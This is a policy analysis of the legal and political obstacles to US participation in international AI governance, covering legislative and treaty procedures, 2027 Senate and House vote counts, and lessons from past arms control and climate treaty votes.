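# The Political Feasibility of International AI Governance in the United States

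## How the United States makes laws and international commitments

International AI governance is the effort to bring artificial intelligence under rules that more than one country follows. Proposals range from shared safety tests to treaties that would cap the computing power a company may use to train a model. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. American companies build many of these models, so a scheme without the United States would miss much of what it was meant to govern. The success of international governance therefore depends in large part on whether American federal politics can produce a binding rule on AI, either as a domestic law or as a commitment to other countries that the government then keeps.

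Any such measure has to meet five conditions, any of which can fail on its own: legal authority, enough votes, the president's support, administrative capacity and durability. A court can strike down even a popular and well-staffed programme if no statute or constitutional power supports it. The Senate often requires three fifths or two thirds of the vote, so a measure with a comfortable majority can still lose. Even when Congress is keen, the president may veto the bill, decline to open a negotiation, or leave a treaty unratified after the Senate has approved it. Agencies need the staff, money and expertise to carry out the law, and an agency with no inspectors cannot fulfil a mandate to inspect data centres. Finally, if the next president can quickly cancel a rule, companies and foreign governments have a reason to wait before acting on it.

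### From bill to law

A member of the House of Representatives, which has 435 seats, or the Senate, which has 100, introduces a bill. The chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills stop there without a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor, where passage takes a simple majority, or 218 votes if every member votes.

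Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where the rules let senators debate without limit. A minority can use that right to keep a bill from ever reaching a final vote, which is called a filibuster. Cloture, the vote that ends debate, normally takes 60 senators. Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* explains that a senator no longer has to keep talking to filibuster. An objection is enough, and 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. The filibuster grew out of an 1806 change to the Senate's own procedures, not out of the Constitution. That change removed the existing way of ending debate by simple majority.

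Some Senate business does not need 60 votes. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, can pass with 51, but there are strict limits on what they can contain, and they probably could not include a licensing regime for AI developers. Nominations also need only a simple majority, so the Senate can confirm the head of an agency more easily than it can give that agency a new power.

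Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. If the president does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law provided Congress is still in session. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not completed this process when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one.

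Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill often attach its text to another bill that Congress expects to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy. Congress used it in 2022 to tighten reporting requirements for international agreements and in 2023 to restrict withdrawal from NATO.

### Four kinds of international commitment

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for agreements approved by the Senate under Article II of the Constitution, as the Congressional Research Service report *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains. They call other binding international agreements executive agreements. The United States also makes international commitments that are not legally binding.

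| Instrument | Who must consent | Does it bind? | Does it change domestic law? | How a president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Some provisions take effect as federal law; others need a statute | Presidents usually withdraw alone, though their power to do so is in dispute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities in both houses | Yes | Yes, so far as the statute behind it provides | Presidents claim they can give notice alone, which some scholars dispute; the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
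| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Rarely, outside narrow fields such as the settlement of claims | Alone |
| Political commitment | The president or an agency | No | No | Alone, usually at once |

The executive branch negotiates a treaty, the Senate votes on a resolution of consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent. A reservation changes U.S. obligations under the treaty, and the other party must accept it. An understanding states how the United States interprets a particular clause. The president cannot ratify without accepting the conditions, so negotiations may have to resume even after the Senate consents.

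The main attraction of a congressional-executive agreement is that it does not need two thirds of the Senate. It still usually needs 60 votes there rather than 51, because Congress approves it through a bill, which is subject to cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023), Congress can give its approval before the negotiation, after it, or at both stages. The CLOUD Act of 2018 gave approval in advance by letting the executive branch conclude data-sharing agreements with foreign governments that meet a detailed list of privacy and civil-liberties requirements. For trade agreements, Congress has more often reserved the right to review the final text. Under "report-and-wait" laws, the president submits the text and Congress considers it under expedited procedures. Some of these laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress votes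 it down, while others require a vote in favour. An AI agreement could use the same procedures, but Congress would first have to pass a law creating them.

A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress. Presidents have used such agreements for major matters, including the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Their legal basis is strongest where the Constitution gives the president exclusive power, as with the recognition of foreign governments. Mulligan writes that where Congress shares the power, a court may count Congress's silence or tacit approval in the president's favor, but that it is unclear whether a court would give effect to an agreement Congress opposes. Regulating commercial AI developers falls within Congress's power over commerce, so a sole executive agreement is poorly suited to it.

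Recent administrations have nonetheless read the president's own powers broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists binding agreements for which the State Department cited only Article II, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the agreement that set up the multilateral Board of Peace. Some scholars go further and argue that a president needs no specific source of authority to conclude a binding agreement if existing law already lets the government carry it out and Congress has not expressly opposed it. The Obama administration made a similar argument for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Critics answer that the separation of powers requires a grant of authority from the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. If the scholars are right, a president could bind the United States to AI measures, but only those that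 agencies can already take.

Political commitments carry moral and diplomatic weight but impose no legal duty. The best-known example is the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 Cold War states made promises about borders, human rights and cooperation. The executive branch claims it can make such commitments without asking Congress. It has already made one on AI, a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department again relied on Article II alone as its authority.

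The choice among the four is mostly up to the president. No court has defined which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide, holding that the question was political. The State Department considers eight factors when choosing, including past practice, Congress's preference, any intended effect on state laws, and whether the agreement can operate without new legislation.

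Arms control is a partial exception. Arms control agreements customarily go to the Senate, and a 1961 statute, since amended, generally bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. An agreement to limit military AI might well fall under that statute. It is unclear whether a cap on commercial training runs would count as a limit on armaments.

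Congress has much less power to push a reluctant president towards an agreement. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, holds that a law dictating the time, scope or objectives of a negotiation can intrude on the president's powers. One appeals court agreed, and refused to enforce a statute that required the secretary of state to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. Congress still passes such laws, and presidents have sometimes treated them as advice. Encouragement has sometimes worked on presidents who were willing to negotiate, as when non-binding resolutions helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty.

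### Why a treaty on private companies usually needs a statute as well

The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but ratification is often not enough to make a treaty's provisions enforceable in court. Courts distinguish self-executing provisions, which take effect as federal law once the treaty is in force, from non-self-executing ones, which courts will not enforce until Congress passes a statute. A provision is non-self-executing if its text shows that intention, or if the Senate consented on that understanding. Many courts and commentators also include provisions that require the use of a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone. Lower courts have put spending in this category, and have suggested that criminal penalties and taxes belong there too.

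If a treaty required AI developers to report their largest training runs and admit inspectors, an agency would need the power to demand the reports, and only Congress could appropriate money for the inspectors' salaries. Companies that refused would have to face some penalty, and if it were criminal, Congress would have to create the offence. Congress would normally do all this through implementing legislation, a domestic statute that gives agencies the powers they need to carry out an international agreement. Like any ordinary bill, it must pass the House, which has no say over the treaty itself, and it needs cloture in the Senate and the president's signature. A treaty on private companies therefore needs this legislation as well as the approval of two thirds of the Senate, unless existing statutes already give the agencies enough power.

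If the treaty comes into force and the statute does not, existing domestic law still applies and companies have no new obligations. But the United States remains responsible to its treaty partners, because international law does not excuse a country whose legislature failed to act. Presidents often avoid this mismatch by delaying ratification until the legislation is in place. Politicians have disagreed since the country's early years about whether Congress has a duty to pass such legislation. In 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House was obliged to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain, and James Madison replied that a House with no choice would be "the mere instrument of the will of another department". No court has settled the question.

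Treaties do have one legal advantage. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass a law to implement a valid treaty even on a subject that the Constitution might otherwise reserve to the states. Some scholars argue that the ruling does not extend to executive agreements. The difference may not matter much for AI. Frontier developers sell across state and national borders, so Congress can probably regulate them under its commerce power anyway.

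A president cannot use any of the other instruments to bypass Congress here. A political commitment does not change domestic law, and a sole executive agreement cannot appropriate money. A president who wants to bind companies without a new statute must rely on authority granted by an existing one.

### The move from treaties to other instruments

Presidents now make few of the country's commitments by treaty. Mulligan reports an estimate that executive agreements account for more than 90 percent of American international agreements. That figure covers only binding agreements, and some commitments have since shifted to non-binding ones. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the legal scholars Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, who judged that most of the important agreements of three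 successive administrations were non-binding. When the three scholars sued for records, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements of its own.

Congress tracks the executive branch's international agreements mainly through the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which it passed after legislators discovered military base and assistance agreements they hadn't been told about. The act originally covered only binding agreements. Since September 2023, the State Department has also had to report non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. It must report after signature and again when the instrument takes effect, explaining the legal authority each time.

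The first results come from *International Commitments* (2026), an audit that Congress required from the Government Accountability Office. The State Department reported 311 binding agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) puts the number of non-binding instruments at 88, or 28 percent. Ninety of the 311 reached Congress late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. In one case Congress learned of an agreement about five months after its conclusion. The auditors estimate that the department met the 120-day deadline for posting texts and legal authority on its website about 53 percent of the time. It met the deadline more often for non-binding instruments (78 percent) than for binding agreements (38 percent), the reverse of what one might expect if the government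 were trying to hide its informal deals. Administrative errors, slow mail and late paperwork from other agencies explain much of the delay.

The explanations of legal authority are a more serious weakness. The department generally cited particular statutes, treaties or constitutional provisions for binding agreements, but for non-binding ones it used a single blanket statement about the president's Article II power to conduct diplomacy and did not ask the agencies involved for anything more specific. The Government Accountability Office made seven recommendations, and the department accepted five. Hollis, a former lawyer in the department's treaty office, thinks matters have got worse since the audit period ended, citing deportation, trade and defence agreements that the Trump administration has neither published nor explained. Part of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Lawfare, the outlet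 that published the article.

Late notice matters because the early report is supposed to give Congress a chance to act before an agreement takes effect. An agreement can take effect months after it is signed, and in that time Congress could restrict it or withhold money. Prompt reporting would still leave a gap, because the act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A non-binding understanding about AI between two militaries could be exempt, and Congress might never see the text.

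### Whether a president may withdraw alone

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The procedure for ending treaties has instead come from practice, which has been inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces that practice from 1798, when Congress declared four treaties with France no longer binding. Through most of the nineteenth century the two branches shared the decision, with Congress, or occasionally the Senate alone, authorising or instructing the president to give notice, and presidents complied. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without seeking approval from Congress or the Senate, and over the following century unilateral action by the president became the normal way to end a treaty.

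Defenders of unilateral withdrawal argue that the president represents the country abroad. They also compare treaties to appointments, since the Senate must consent to many senior officials but the president has wide power to dismiss them alone. Opponents compare treaties to statutes, arguing that both are supreme law and that a statute can be ended only through the procedure that made it, so ending a treaty should require at least the Senate's consent. Defenders reply that the Supremacy Clause places both above state law without making them alike in every respect. Most foreign relations scholars appear to take the middle position that the president may withdraw alone if international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it.

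Whether Congress can restrict the president's power to withdraw from treaties is now disputed. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. President Trump gave notice to the other parties in 2020 without waiting. The Office of Legal Counsel defended the decision with an apparently new claim, that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president and Congress cannot restrict it. Congress responded in 2023 by passing Section 1250A of the defence act, which the president signed. The section, the first law of its kind, forbids a president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress.

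Nobody knows which side would win in court, or whether a court would hear the case. Judges have dismissed past challenges as political questions, including in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). A 2012 Supreme Court decision makes such a dismissal less likely when a president defies a specific statute. Standing may be the harder obstacle, because plaintiffs must show a concrete personal injury and members of Congress have often failed to do so. If a court reached the merits, it would be skeptical of a president acting against a statute and would ask whether the power the president claims is exclusive. The Congressional Research Service concludes only that both sides would have arguments.

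It is safest to assume that an AI treaty would last only as long as successive presidents wanted it to. Congress could put a provision like Section 1250A in the implementing statute, but that protection is untested. The statute would be harder to undo than the treaty, because a president who left the treaty would still need Congress to repeal the statute, but its enforcement would depend on agencies that the same president runs.

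### Who holds power, and the votes they lack

Donald Trump is president until January 2029. The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The Democratic caucus in the Senate will have 56 members (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two who sit with the party but don't belong to it (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). In the House, the Democrats have 260 seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*), and the Republicans have 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December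 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

The sums below assume that there are no vacancies, that every member votes, and that every member of the Democratic caucus votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Consent to an Article II treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
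| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Two Democratic wins in Louisiana would reduce the last figure to 28. Absences can reduce the number of votes needed for treaties and veto overrides, which require two thirds of those present and voting, but not for cloture, which requires 60 votes when no Senate seats are vacant, regardless of how many senators attend.

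It is optimistic to assume that all Democrats will vote together. Several of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, and a bill will need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who opposes it. The margin is wider in the House, where a bill would still pass if 42 Democrats defected. Democrats will also control committee chairs and floor time from January, so a bill's sponsors will look first to Democratic leaders for a hearing.

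The four missing votes for cloture would not matter if the Senate changed its rule, which 51 senators can do by setting a new precedent. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party divided on the question. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary from Independent Voter News, a group that campaigns on election reform, names four caucus members who publicly oppose outright abolition: Fetterman, Rosen, Warner and King. That leaves 52 members, one more than the change requires. Chuck Schumer, whom the caucus re-elected as its leader on 1 December, has not committed either way since the election.

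A smaller change might help legislation on subjects like AI more, because some AI proposals have sponsors in both parties. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed keeping the 60-vote threshold in general but letting bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. Their plan needs 67 votes, though, and Daines leaves the Senate in January.

Even if the Senate abolished the filibuster, its bills would still go to President Trump. Under the present rules, a bill he is willing to sign needs the votes of four Republican senators. Overriding his veto would take eleven, plus about 30 Republicans in the House, all voting against a president of their own party. Congress cannot override the president on a treaty, because only the president can negotiate and ratify one.

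## What happened to earlier security and climate agreements

Even if every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would need eleven Republican votes in the Senate that convenes in January. Four treaties that the Senate voted on between 1997 and 2022 give some idea of when Republicans vote for a treaty. Democratic presidents submitted all four, and no Democrat voted against any of them, so Republicans decided each result.

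| Treaty | Senate vote | Votes needed | Republicans in favour, of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 of 55 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51, one "present" | 67 | 4 of 54 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 of 39 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 21 of 48 |

ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* gives the party split for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the other splits follow from the roll calls.

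### Chemical weapons: first the treaty, then the statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, acquisition and use of chemical weapons, and subjects private chemical plants as well as military sites to international inspection. The Senate took more than four years to consent to it, although approval had looked easy. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had shaped the treaty, Congress had ordered the destruction of the American chemical arsenal in 1985, and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry all backed it. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) blame both the White House and Senate Republicans for the delay in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Smithson and Parachini worked on the campaign for the treaty, so they are not neutral about its opponents.

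The Clinton administration did little to get the Chemical Weapons Convention ratified while Democrats held the Senate, and they lost their majority in the 1994 elections. Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed the treaty, then became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and could block it there. The two parties agreed to vote by September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty days before the deadline, and the White House withdrew it. The treaty was revived after Hungary became the sixty-fifth country to ratify it in October 1996, because it would now take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States.

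The date helped supporters argue against delay, but it also gave Helms and the majority leader, Trent Lott, a reason to demand more concessions. They asked for a reorganisation of the State Department and for Senate votes on changes to two other arms control treaties. The convention forbids reservations, so senators put their demands about the treaty itself into 28 conditions. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry them out and added that no condition could change the Constitution's division of powers.

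Several conditions protect American companies from the inspectors, according to *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, a summary in Voteview's database of congressional votes. If a plant's owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant. No sample from an American site may go to a foreign laboratory. Krepon and colleagues thought the rule on samples would do real damage, because China, Russia and Iran could copy it and leave inspectors with less evidence everywhere. An AI treaty would raise the same concern about companies' trade secrets, since inspectors might ask to see training records or a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

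Inspectors still needed a domestic law before they could enter private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In May 1998 the Senate voted 90 to 4 for a bill that included one (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 444*), but the bill also imposed sanctions on firms helping Iran's missile programme, and Clinton vetoed it because of the sanctions. Congress then passed the implementing provisions as part of a large spending law in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate had approved the treaty. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* set criminal and civil penalties, and under the U.S. Code officials must ask for the owner's consent before they seek a warrant.

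### New START and the price of Republican votes

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, few people expected a fight when the two presidents signed the treaty in April 2010. American military leaders and nearly every former Republican secretary of state endorsed it, but Senate Republican leaders opposed it.

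The White House bargained mainly with Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona who wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. It offered a ten-year plan worth about $80 billion. After Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections, the White House raised the plan to about $85 billion, but Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new members arrived. A Senate aide told Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, that "the price for New START just went up". The administration still pushed for a vote in December. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, and Kyl voted against it. The Washington Times (2010) reported that no ratified arms control pact of this kind had received fewer votes in favour.

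The Senate wrote the bargain into its resolution, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Before the treaty took effect, the president had to certify an intention to modernise or replace the bombers, missiles and submarines that carry nuclear weapons, and to speed up the design of two weapons facilities. The president also had to tell Russia that the United States would keep improving its missile defences. The administration promised to spend more on nuclear weapons to get a treaty limiting them passed. That promise was limited, because if Congress later appropriated less than the ten-year plan called for, the president only had to send it a report on how to make up the difference.

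New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and when the treaty lapsed, President Trump said he wanted a new one instead of an extension. Restoring binding limits would take a new agreement and, if the government follows its usual practice for arms control, another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

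### Kigali: the statute came first

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants that warm the climate. Some Republicans asked Trump during his first term to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). In December 2020, Congress acted without the treaty by passing the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to cut production and consumption of these chemicals by 85 percent by 2036.

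By the time Biden submitted the amendment in 2021, American companies already had to meet nearly the same schedule. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, supported it for that reason. In the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022), she points out that ratification would give the agency no new power and require no further legislation. Supporters could then focus on trade. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2022), one supporter cites industry estimates of 33,000 manufacturing jobs and $4.8 billion a year in extra exports, and warns that American firms would lose access to important markets if the Senate refused.

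The Montreal Protocol treats China as a developing country, which gives it a slower schedule. Senators voted 96 to 0 for an amendment from Dan Sullivan of Alaska declaring that China is not a developing country and directing the secretary of state to propose removing it from the protocol's list. Sullivan then voted against the treaty, much as Kyl had done in 2010. John Barrasso, whose committee had managed the domestic law, also voted against it. Concessions to a treaty's critics seem to win over other senators more often than the critics themselves.

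### The test ban and the argument over verification

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would forbid all nuclear explosions. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, and the Democrat Robert Byrd answered "present" (*Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, Congressional Record, 1999). That left the treaty 19 votes short.

Helms had refused to move the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for two years. When Democrats threatened to hold up other business, Lott surprised them by offering a vote within days, and they accepted because the alternative was no vote until the next Congress. Arms Control Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) reports that the treaty was defeated 12 days after the agreement to hold a vote, with 18 hours allotted for floor debate and one amendment allowed for each party's leadership. The Intermediate-Range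 Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had received 23 days of committee hearings alone.

Opponents argued that the Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting very small tests at its Arctic site. Clinton conceded that such tests were hard to detect, but said the treaty would bring 321 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections, so the United States would know more with it than without it. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a test small enough to escape notice would have no military significance. Much of the dispute was therefore about how much undetected cheating is acceptable under a treaty. The same question would arise under an AI agreement about training runs small enough to hide.

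A second objection concerned America's own weapons. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in them would inevitably fall without testing. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories spoke of "uncharted waters" but supported the treaty, provided that Congress fully funded the programme replacing the tests.

By the day before the vote, 62 senators had signed a letter saying they preferred to delay it. Changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and Helms, Kyl and a few others refused. Richard Lugar, the Republican who had done the most for the Chemical Weapons Convention, voted no.

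### Kyoto and the terms the Senate set in advance

The Senate can oppose a treaty before governments agree on it. On 25 July 1997, about four months before governments met in Kyoto to agree limits on greenhouse gases, senators adopted a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel by 95 votes to none, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997).

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) had no legal force, but it showed the president which climate agreements the Senate would reject. It opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new limits on developed countries' emissions without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period. Governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the Kyoto talks would place no new commitments on developing countries, including China and India, so no protocol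 negotiated on that basis could meet the Senate's conditions. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Kigali Amendment suggests that senators do not always object to unequal terms, because 69 of them accepted a slower schedule for China once American manufacturers stood to gain. An AI treaty that bound American developers but not Chinese ones would be much more like the Kyoto Protocol.

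### Paris and Iran: agreements made without the Senate

After the struggle over chemical weapons, Krepon and colleagues predicted that presidents would look for "creative ways around senate gridlock", and Barack Obama found two in 2015.

The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding in international law, but Obama joined it without asking the Senate, which would have refused. American negotiators could therefore accept only duties that agencies could meet under existing statutes, mainly the Clean Air Act. The talks nearly collapsed at the end over whether developed countries "shall" or "should" cut emissions across their economies, because "shall" might have created a duty that needed the Senate's consent.

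Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the withdrawal did not take effect until November 2020. The agreement barred members from giving notice for three years after it entered into force, then required them to wait another year. Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. The agreement's exit rules slowed both withdrawals more than anything in American law did.

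The nuclear deal between Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union limited Iran's uranium enrichment and opened its facilities to inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. Williams notes in *Text and Structure in Historical Context* that the executive branch was "cagey" about the deal's legal form, though scholars commonly class it as a non-binding commitment. The president could carry out the American side using powers over sanctions that Congress had already granted. Congress almost unanimously passed a law giving itself a review of the deal, but a resolution of disapproval failed after Senate Democrats filibustered it. Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, and Iran resumed the nuclear work it had given up.

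In 2021 twenty-four senators sponsored a bill to require that any new agreement with Iran go through the Senate as a treaty. Williams doubts that treaty status would have saved the first agreement, since presidents have repeatedly left Senate-approved treaties on their own authority. In January 2026, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention, however, has lasted through five changes of president. A statute and a supportive industry back it, and no later president has pushed to leave it.

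### What separated success from failure

Industry support mattered most when a treaty regulated private business. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members held more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, backed the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. But industry support was not enough to get the treaty ratified in 1996, when Republican staff were refusing to meet the industry's lobbyists, and New START passed without regulating any commercial industry. Supporting these treaties also cost companies little, because chemical firms did not sell nerve gas and refrigerant makers had substitutes ready to export. A cap on AI training would restrict the main product of the companies it covered, which none of the successful treaties did.

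An existing domestic law removed the argument over new regulation from the Kigali debate. Such a law is not essential, since the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention well before Congress passed the implementing statute. Already complying with a treaty's terms is not enough to secure approval either. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but the Senate still rejected a treaty that would have made the halt permanent. Passing a statute first could still help with AI, because a bill that the president will sign needs seven fewer Republican senators than a treaty does. Some of those seven might then support the treaty if it required nothing new of American companies.

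Whether a treaty can be verified predicts Senate approval less well than the debates suggest. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 even though more than fifty former officials, including Caspar Weinberger and Dick Cheney, opposed it, partly on the ground that nobody could verify it. It rejected the test ban in 1999 despite that treaty's monitoring network. One difference was that senators and officials had time in 1997 to spend about thirty hours negotiating over specific worries and turn many of them into conditions, which the rushed schedule of 1999 made almost impossible. More time might not have saved the test ban, though, because Lott called the vote believing that Republicans already had enough votes to defeat it.

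The president's party is the hardest factor to judge because Democratic presidents submitted every treaty in the table. Krepon and colleagues observe that most Democratic senators usually support ratification, so a Republican president who wanted an AI treaty might win most Democrats' votes, along with those of Republicans who would have refused a Democratic president. But a Republican president might not seek ratification even under favorable conditions. The Kigali Amendment had Republican support and a willing industry, yet a Republican president left it for a Democratic successor to submit.

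### How far the record supports a forecast

Four votes are too few to estimate a probability, and three successes out of four overstate how likely the Senate is to approve a treaty. Senate leaders seldom schedule votes they expect to lose, and presidents may never submit a treaty at all, as happened with Kyoto. The test ban, the one failure among the four, is unusual mainly because it reached the floor.

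The Senate has also changed. Krepon and colleagues were already complaining in 1997 that the internationalist wing of the Republican Party had collapsed, and the two parties have moved further apart since. Republican support for treaties has fluctuated, however, rather than steadily declined. Of the Republican senators who voted, about 53 percent supported the chemical weapons treaty, 7 percent the test ban, 33 percent New START and 44 percent Kigali. Eleven of the 44 Republicans in the next Senate would be 25 percent, which is within that range. But Kigali, which had the most Republican support of the recent treaties, was a trade-friendly environmental agreement, and the last major arms control treaty, New START, passed sixteen years ago. John Thune, who became the Senate Republican leader in 2025, voted against both.

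The cases are therefore more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating an AI treaty's chances. The Senate has also never voted on a bilateral arms control treaty with China, so the cases don't cover the situation an AI treaty is most likely to present.

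## The United States and the multilateral forums on AI

The United States has already signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was among the first signatories on 5 September 2024, under President Biden. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

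The convention is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

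Even if it enters into force, the convention would require little of frontier developers. Governments have to apply its principles to their own use of AI, but each can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies as well, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead. A future president could probably join on the same terms as Ukraine without asking Congress for new rules for AI companies.

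### From soft commitments to open rejection

Most other American commitments on AI have been non-binding, and presidents of both parties have made them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces them back to 2019, when the first Trump administration endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A year later, the administration helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, and led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly.

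The break came in February 2025, when the second Trump administration declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, although it too was non-binding. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office and has become the administration's main voice on the subject, recalls in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance went to Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". At the time of the Paris summit, American officials had not yet rejected global governance as such.

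The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is the administration's main strategy document, and its third pillar covers diplomacy and security. The plan supports "likeminded nations working together", but says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulations and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. As CSIS points out, Kratsios argued in later speeches for giving those bodies a smaller role, although the administration could have tried to counter Chinese influence by working harder inside them.

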